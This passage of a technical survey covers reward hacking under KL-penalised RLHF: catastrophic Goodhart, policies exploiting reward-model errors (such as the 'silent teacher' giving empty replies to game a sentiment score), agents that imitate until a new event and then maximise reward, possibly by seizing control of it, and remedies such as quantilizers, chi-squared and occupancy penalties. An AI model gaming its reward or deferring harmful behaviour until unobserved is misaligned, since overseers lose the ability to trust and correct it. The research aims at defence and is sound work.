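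Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive theorem. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's mean true reward rises without limit as β falls to zero. The exact solution shows why, because its exp(*r*/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. When the two are independent under the reference, the error's factor has no effect on the distribution of true rewards. The policy ends up with the same true rewards as if it had trained on the true reward itself, although it uses extra KL on useless error. (For an optimum to exist at every β, the tails must fall faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do.)

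Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. A weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every level of quality, isn't enough. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward equals true quality except on responses within one standard deviation of the mean, where it adds normal noise with mean zero and variance 4. A very high proxy reward then almost always comes from one of these middling responses with large positive noise, so selecting for ever higher proxy rewards never raises average true quality more than about one standard deviation above the mean.

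Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse dependent errors more generally, though they model optimisation as keeping only responses above a proxy threshold and not as training with a KL penalty. For jointly normal distributions, each extra unit of proxy reward brings an expected true reward of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{true}, \text{error})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{true}, \text{error})}$$

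With zero covariance, this is the ratio from Gao and colleagues' noise argument. It is always positive when the true reward varies more than the error, the case Majka and El-Mhamdi study. But if the error varies more, the ratio can be negative. With variances of 1 for the true reward and 4 for the error, and a covariance of −1.5, each additional unit of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a unit. The same ratio applies to the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because reweighting a joint normal distribution by exp(*r*/β) only shifts its means.

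Light tails therefore don't guarantee a good outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true reward is small. Selecting for the proxy then drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. This result complicates the picture in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), whose conclusions about the importance of tails are similar to those of Kwa and colleagues.

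### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens.

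Since sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's responses averaged 0.33. The chat model gave that sequence a log-probability of about −1,340, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 in mean reward. Best-of-*n* sampling reaches that KL only when it picks from about 1.7 million responses. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous rewards at low KL that the theorem requires.

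This is decent evidence about two small reward models, but others may differ. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so its reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still relevant in practice if the largest rewards are huge and the tail looks heavy up to them. Kwa and colleagues think this is more likely when rewards come from open-ended real-world outcomes, such as profits.

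Light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence between error and true reward, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to evaluate the results. To make the tails of the reward distribution heavier, they raised the size of each normalised score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 before training and kept its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, while a score of 1 stays the same and the ranking of responses does not change. When they trained with a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores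 rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL divergence with higher-order Rényi divergences. The Rényi family includes KL, and its higher orders penalise large probability ratios more heavily. In the worked case above, the second-order divergence is about 4.6 nats in all three rows of the table, so making the errors rarer and larger no longer reduces the penalty. In the experiments, the stronger model's scores levelled off instead of collapsing.

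These experiments support the idea that extreme scores make a KL penalty less reliable, but they don't show catastrophic Goodhart itself. The collapse came as the divergence grew, whereas the theorem concerns policies that stay very close to the reference. The comparison between penalties is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, but raising scores to a high power changes their scale, and so changes how strong the penalty is relative to the reward. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the same β gives a penalty at least as strong.

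In a second experiment, which used no artificial transformation, the policy learned to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Such attacks can earn very high scores for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and an independent reward model's scores rose and then fell. Having a heavier tail than a normal distribution is a weaker condition than being heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense, but the result suggests that a reward model can show no extreme errors on ordinary text and still make them on other inputs.

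### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves only that bad policies with a tiny KL divergence exist, so training won't necessarily reach one. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one family among many that score well. They think the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing during training, in which case the true reward might grow too.

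Reinforcement learning also has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. In the worked case, the reference would produce a response with an error above 10,000 about once in 100 million samples. Training could still approach such responses gradually, through ones with smaller errors. But a commenter on the blog version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that developers would notice, because a reward that rare and large enough to change the policy would be an obvious outlier in the training data. The post had originally claimed that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference by watching its actions. Its author changed "impossible" to "difficult" and said the main worry was future training methods in which people could not inspect the rewards so easily.

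Kwa and colleagues see more danger in training to a fixed KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their style tasks. Once a policy sometimes produces extreme errors, making those errors more extreme raises the proxy reward with little increase in KL. Improving ordinary responses raises the reward much less for the same increase in KL. With total KL fixed, the policy would therefore tend to sacrifice quality for worse hacks. They argue this from a toy model and did not prove it.

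The simplest remedy is to limit the reward. If the reward is between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference can raise its expected reward by at most about 0.07. Rules that mark an answer right or wrong already limit the reward this way. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits a learned reward by training on the estimated probability that people would prefer the response to a reference response, and attributes the method's stability to this limit. But limits can do harm where extreme values are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both exceed the cap.

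Capping the reward prevents unlimited gains, but a policy can still exploit the reward while staying close to the reference. It can always produce an exploit with a KL divergence of only log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference produces that exploit. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore allows any exploit that the reference produces at least once in about 22,000 responses. The protection this limit offers depends on which exploits the reference produces that often.

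### Acts that a predictor cannot rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for references that learn by imitation. Such a reference only approximates the people it imitates, and a policy can be close to it in KL without being close to those people, even when the reference is. The policy might therefore do something harmful that trusted people would never do and a model of them would almost never do, which is what keeping it close to the reference was hoped to prevent.

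KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the reference, and the reference close to trusted people, while the policy is far from those people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, and the reference gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches them. The divergence from the people to the reference is 0.01 nats, so by the usual standard the reference is an excellent imitation. A policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from that policy to the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something they never do.

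Training the reference model to predict what people do makes KL(people‖reference) small, but it barely penalizes the model for giving some probability to things people never do. The KL penalty then keeps KL(policy‖reference) small. Even when both are small, KL(policy‖people), the divergence that matters for safety, can be large.

The main theorem makes this worse. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every possible program for generating what comes next. A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the predictor updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Here it has watched trusted people act, and it serves as the reference for an agent that maximises some reward. The proof has four steps:

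1. Take any program in the predictor's collection and give it a twin, which makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then predicts whatever behaviour earns nearly the maximum reward. An example is "act as these people do until 2040, then maximise reward".
2. The twin needs only some fixed number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward, and to search for a policy. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
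3. Until the event occurs, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, the twins together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. A policy that now switches to maximising reward has a KL divergence of at most Δ log 2, or about 0.7 nats per bit, for the rest of the agent's existence.

The bound does not depend on how safe the people were or on how long the agent runs. More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that is still new takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. An agent could also imitate the reference, without adding any divergence from it, until a suitable event occurs.

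Whether this is dangerous depends on whether near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be for an advanced agent acting in the real world, because taking control of the reward could be the surest way to maximise it. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and treat it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning.

If the extra description took 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 690 nats, far more than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted in their style tasks, so the theorem doesn't show that such a small budget is unsafe. It applies most directly to agents that act for a long time, whose total budget could reach hundreds of nats even if the average per action is tiny.

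### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference for the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher's policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment model scored the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

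The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty, but could not find a strength that worked. Either the policy got a reward high enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. They then built a policy whose total KL over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget, and trained versions with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The policies learned to give empty replies. When the teacher's reply was empty, the student's tended to be empty too, and the sentiment model scored that as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so many of these exchanges fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the policy began giving empty replies consistently early in the conversation, and also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the policy used most of them to make empty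 replies more likely and partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

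A policy with a budget of 10 nats can consistently do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, their policy was within 10 nats of the reference but more than 10 nats from the human writing that the reference had learned to predict.

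The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a predictor can leave enough probability on a simple, unlikely behaviour for reinforcement learning to exploit it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, which the theorem also needs. The reward was also easy to exploit, and they tested only a base model as the reference. Web text contains many broken transcripts and blank lines, so SFT on good conversations might make the KL penalty for silence much larger.

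### Why total KL matters more than KL per token

The silent policies used most of their KL budget in the first few replies. Falling silent added a lot of divergence because the reference assigned a high probability to the teacher speaking. After several empty exchanges, the reference predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost none. The total KL divergence of a conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a policy can diverge sharply once, when it switches behaviour, and then keep the new behaviour for the rest of the conversation with little added divergence.

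This makes the average KL per token misleading. Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the same total budgets, which halved the KL available per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A budget of 20 nats is about 0.08 nats per token in the short conversations and 0.04 in the long ones, so a developer who watched only the average would have thought the worse policy was safer.

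For the same reason, a per-token limit becomes weaker as responses get longer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response is allowed 2 nats in total, but an agent that writes 100,000 tokens is allowed 1,000. That is enough for many switches like the silent teacher's, or for one that is extremely unlikely under the reference.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over its hypotheses. Where the hypotheses differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

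For example, suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible: a teacher answers 90% of the time and is silent otherwise, or a teacher always answers. Averaging them gives silence a probability of 5%, so a policy that is always silent has a KL divergence of only log 20, or about 3 nats, from the average. The pessimistic imitator answers with probability 90% and asks for help the other 10% of the time. Because it gives silence zero probability, no finite KL budget would allow a policy to ever be silent.

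The guarantee holds whenever the set contains the true description of the trusted people. In that case, the imitator never gives an action more probability than those people do, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. Any policy within the divergence budget for the imitator is therefore also within it for the people. This argument doesn't need the triangle inequality, which the divergence doesn't satisfy. With high probability, a large enough set contains the true description at all times, provided that the predictor initially gave that description some weight.

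Requests for help become rarer over time, though the proof allows the decline to be slow. It shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all steps. A probability equal to one over the square root of the number of steps would meet this condition, and would still be 1% after 10,000 steps.

Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. That would be hard to establish, because models trained on similar web pages might all assign some probability to the same bad behaviour, and taking the lowest of those probabilities would still leave the behaviour possible.

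*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related but more practical method, which combines several models when they generate text rather than during training. The algorithm picks a model at random and samples a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average across all the models. If it rejects too many responses in a row, it gives no answer. With the two hypotheses above as the models and *s* = 1, it would accept an answer about 95% of the time and never accept silence. The algorithm requires only that each model can calculate the probability of a given response, but it still depends on some of the models being safe.

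A pessimistic reference would also restrict what a policy can usefully learn. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that if one can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, one can probably extrapolate from past behaviour too. A further reply was that rewards can be extrapolated further, because someone can recognise a cure for malaria as good without being able to imagine taking the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this objection, and claim only that their approach could lead to safe performance somewhat better than a human's.

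The restriction would also affect ordinary habits, such as repeating a common misconception. If the trusted people usually repeat it, and one plausible hypothesis is that they always do, the pessimistic imitator gives the correct answer a probability of zero. The policy could then never learn to give that answer, however highly it is rewarded.

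## Other ways to measure distance from the reference

The failures described so far could come from having a reference at all, or from using KL divergence to measure distance from it. A policy can make a very rare response far more likely with only a small increase in KL divergence. Other measures limit such changes more strictly, and some compare where a policy's actions lead instead of the actions themselves. These measures fix part of the problem, but none of them distinguishes rare good responses from rare bad ones.

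### Capping how much more likely a response can become

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a strict limit of this kind, the quantilizer, for a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it accidentally causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted reference might take by their proxy reward and samples from the top fraction *q*, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring action. With *q* = 0.01, it samples from the best-scoring 1% of the reference's behaviour, picking each action in proportion to how likely the reference is to take it.

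No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference. For any harm *c*(*y*) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(y)]$$

The guarantee holds even if nobody can measure the harm or has thought of it in advance.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on how much more likely any output can become. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference, and its KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the reference does something harmful once in a million tries, the quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence could do it 38% of the time.

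Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee. It can only choose a response that appears among its *n* samples, so no response becomes more than *n* times as likely. Gao and colleagues still found that true reward eventually fell as *n* grew, so the guarantee can allow considerable harm when *n* is large.

The cap depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is harmful 1% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could be harmful every time. The cap also applies to good responses. If the reference gives the right answer once in 10,000 tries, the same quantilizer gives it at most 1% of the time. The caps multiply when an agent makes a series of choices, so ten choices, each with *q* = 0.1, could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely.

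### Why chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL

Chi-squared divergence is a softer way to discourage large increases. It averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages the ratio's logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

If a policy always gives a response that the reference gives once in a thousand tries, the chi-squared divergence is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. For a one-in-a-million response, chi-squared rises to about a million and KL only doubles. (Not every alternative is stricter than KL. Total variation distance, for instance, charges about the same for moving 1% of the probability onto any rare response, however rare it is.)

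Chi-squared also limits how far any average can move. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if a quantity has standard deviation σ under the reference, its means under the policy and the reference differ by at most σ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This applies to the error in a proxy reward, even a heavy-tailed one, as long as its variance is finite. KL gives no such limit for heavy-tailed errors.

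The three-response example from the start shows the difference this can make. The reference gives the bad habit 70% of the time, the good answer 29.9% and the exploit 0.1%. The proxy rewards for these responses are 0, 1 and 3, respectively. The chi-squared columns use a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence.

| Response | KL, β = 0.25 | KL, best β (0.51) | Chi-squared + KL, β = 0.25 | Chi-squared + KL, β = 0.1 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 |
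|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad habit | 0.4% | 22.0% | 25.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Good answer | 9.1% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Exploit | 90.5% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The stricter measures raise the good answer's best share from about 67% to 98% or 99% with the same reference, so in this case the lower share is due to KL. But they work only because the good answer is 299 times as common as the exploit. If both were equally rare, the exploit's higher proxy reward would make it at least as likely as the good answer under any of these methods.

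### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) applies this idea to training on a fixed set of comparisons between the reference's responses. A reward model fitted to these comparisons is accurate on average for the reference's responses. The paper shows that the model's average error on another policy's responses can grow with the square root of that policy's average probability ratio. This ratio equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared penalty tracks how large the reward model's error may be, while KL can stay small as the possible error grows.

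Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. For a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. DPO uses φ(*z*) = log *z*, and χPO uses φ(*z*) = *z* + log *z*. (It also clips the difference inside the logistic function to a fixed range.) Under DPO, each additional β of reward multiplies a response's probability by *e*. Under χPO, once a response is much more likely than it was under the reference, each additional β adds only about one more multiple of its reference probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the KL optimum can make a response up to about 485 million times as likely. The χPO optimum can make it only about 20 times as likely, up to a constant factor.

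The loss keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula that turns a policy into an implicit reward then fails. Any positive weight on the logarithm avoids this without changing the guarantee.

The guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π′ one might have hoped for. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward *J* satisfies, up to a constant factor,

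$$J(\pi') - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, *R* the highest possible reward, *V* a limit on differences in implicit reward, |Π| the number of policies the model can represent, and *C*(π′) the average probability ratio of π′ to the reference. The trained policy should therefore do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data covers well. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding bound for DPO, which depends on the largest value of *C* among all policies the model can represent.

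The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the logistic model with a single underlying reward, that the model can represent the ideal χPO policy, and that differences in implicit reward stay within *V*. The best β also depends on *C*(π′), which nobody knows in advance. If *R* is 5, the factor *e*^(2*R*) is about 22,000, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee if people's preferences don't come from a single reward.

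They illustrate the bound with an example that has four possible responses. In the version with 100 comparisons, the reference gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent response, worth 1, 0.5% of the time, a worthless decoy another 0.5%, and a different worthless response the rest of the time. The excellent response and the decoy are both missing from the data with a probability of about 13%, and the reward model may then confuse the two. With the confused reward model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the decoy 60% of the time and the decent response 40%. The χPO policy gives the decent response 93% of the time and the decoy 3%. Tuning β for the KL penalty raises the share of decent responses to only about 83%.

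Huang and colleagues also tested χPO on a language model with about 1 billion parameters, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
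| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, a β of 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO did about equally well, but χPO was much less sensitive to bad settings. This is partly expected, because χPO adds a second penalty on top of KL and so holds the policy closer to the reference at the same β. The results show that χPO is easier to tune, but they don't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

### Similar actions, different outcomes

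In a forum discussion, one commenter argued that a KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text natural but does little to constrain plans, so a policy could write long, well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. Some arithmetic supports this. If the reference would adopt a certain plan once in a million conversations, a policy that always adopts it incurs a penalty of about 13.8 nats. A slight change in style that adds 0.05 nats per token incurs 15 nats after 300 tokens. The penalty therefore discourages the plan slightly less than the change in style, even though the plan may matter far more.

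Small changes in actions can also add up to a large change in outcomes. Suppose a reference steps left or right with equal probability, while a policy steps left 55% of the time. Their KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the reference is usually within about 60 steps of where it started, but the policy is typically about 100 steps to the left. The total KL of 5 nats reflects some of this drift, but the average per step stays at 0.005 nats however far the policy drifts.

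Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a more serious example in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. One policy gave doses much like the reference's, only slightly smaller on average, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

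They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it encounters and actions it takes in them, usually with less weight on the distant future. In the diabetes simulator, this distribution includes the patient's glucose levels, so a penalty on differences between the two policies' distributions can measure the drift directly.

Occupancy measures are harder to calculate than action probabilities because they depend on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from the reference's. They use its output to estimate the probability ratio, then calculate a penalty from that ratio and subtract it from the proxy reward. They alternate between updating the classifier and updating the policy.

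### When a correlated proxy guarantees real improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the reference to define reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the reference's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars behave as human drivers do. But a policy trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely and left other cars waiting indefinitely. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes a policy that exploits the proxy but still earns more true reward than the reference.

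The definition leads to a lower bound on the true improvement. Let Δ be a policy's gain over the reference and σ the standard deviation of a reward under the reference. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Suppose that a policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 9. If *r* is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.77 standard deviations. If *r* is 0.5, the bound is about −1.2, so the true reward could fall.

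Using the bound requires an estimate of *r*, and therefore some access to the true reward. In some environments, the bound is also zero or less for every policy, even though better policies exist. Still, penalties on action probabilities can't provide a comparable guarantee. For a very broad class of these penalties, including KL and chi-squared, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which a policy improves on the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference.

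They tested the penalties in four simulated environments and one language-model task. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy reward omits the political cost of lockdowns. In the small tomato-watering world, a robot gets extra proxy reward for standing where every tomato looks watered. For the language model, a small reward model provided the proxy reward and a larger one provided the "true" reward. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

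| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
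| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |

Penalising occupancy instead of actions made the largest difference in the glucose simulator. Penalties on actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference, while the occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic, penalties on actions already worked well. In the pandemic simulator, every penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement. A KL penalty on the situations visited did best there, at −10.24, so the benefit came from measuring outcomes and not from using chi-squared.

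These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. The language model experiment also provides limited evidence. It compares only KL with chi-squared, and it treats each complete response as one action, so action and occupancy distances are identical. Chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs.

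### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' objective trusts a single proxy and subtracts a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds hard to compute, but the worst case has an exact formula. Let *g* be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The guaranteed gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

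$$r\,g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

The formula subtracts *g*² from the divergence because raising the proxy requires some movement away from the reference, and *r* already determines how much that movement raises the true reward. Only the remaining movement can lower the true reward in the worst case. In the example above, with a proxy gain of 2, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and *r* = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.77 to 0.83 standard deviations.

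In the traffic simulator, the worst-case reward improved from about −19,600 with the earlier method to −268, measured in standard deviations of reward under the reference. These figures exclude situations that the reference never encountered, where the correlation is uninformative. Part of the improvement came from training the classifier for longer, which raised the earlier method's figure to about −13,500. The extra training made runs much longer in some environments, increasing the running time in the glucose simulator from about 7 hours to 37.

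Protecting against the worst case did not always improve the true reward. The new method did better than the original in the pandemic and glucose simulators but worse in traffic and tomato watering. On the language-model task, the reference scored 15.97, the original method 16.51 and the new one 16.32, so the new method's improvement over the reference was about a third smaller, but the worst-case reward rose from −1.84 to −0.10. How useful this protection is depends on *r*, which Liu and colleagues had to find by search. They suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known about the true correlation.

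The language-model experiments in all three lines of work used single responses. These experiments tested stricter penalties on rare text, but not whether an occupancy penalty would restrain an agent that uses tools or works over many turns, where small changes in each action have the most time to add up.

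## Why habits from pretraining survive alignment training

Saying that a pretraining habit "survives" alignment training can mean that the habit is hard to change, that training changes only the first few words of a response, or that later training easily brings the habit back. There is good evidence that safety training mostly changes how responses begin, and that further training can quickly undo it. There is weaker evidence that pretrained behaviour is especially hard to change, or that models return to that behaviour in particular.

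A KL penalty explains some of this persistence. In the three-response example, a policy trained to the optimum at β = 4 still repeats the misconception 64% of the time, and a smaller β would reduce that rate. DPO can also stall on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. But most experiments on the subject use SFT, which has no reference model or penalty, and pretrained habits persist there too.

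One reason is that training starts from the base model and stops after a limited number of steps, and reinforcement learning is slow to change the probability of rare responses. Take a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, where a higher score means a higher probability. Without a penalty, an average training step changes each score in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right)$$

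where *r̄* is the policy's average reward. If two responses earn the same reward but the policy gives one of them 30% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time, the first gets an update 3,000 times as large. The rare response can stay rare for a long time with no penalty holding it back.

### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. It has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that an aligned model quickly moves back toward that distribution when later training pushes against the alignment. Their argument treats a language model as a tool for compressing text:

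1. A response with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a response with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training raises the probability of the training text, which also shortens its code.
2. A model of limited size can represent only the first part of each response accurately.
3. A model that trains on several datasets together learns the average of their distributions, weighted by size. Pretraining data dominates this average.
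4. Adding a little data from another source, such as later fine-tuning, changes how well the model compresses each of the original datasets. The change is inversely proportional to the dataset's size.

If *D*₁ is the pretraining data, *D*₂ the alignment data and Δ the change in how well the model compresses each, then up to a constant factor

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

If a model were trained on a million times as much pretraining data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data would change about a million times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring more than the stiff one.

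The theorem, however, assumes that the model trains on all the datasets pooled together, so the pretraining data keeps its full weight throughout. In practice, developers train on the datasets in sequence, and during SFT the updates come only from the SFT examples. The order of the datasets, the learning rate and the number of steps all affect the result, but the theorem includes none of them. If pooling described training well, a few thousand SFT examples would hardly matter next to trillions of tokens of web text, yet they change a model's behaviour a great deal. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

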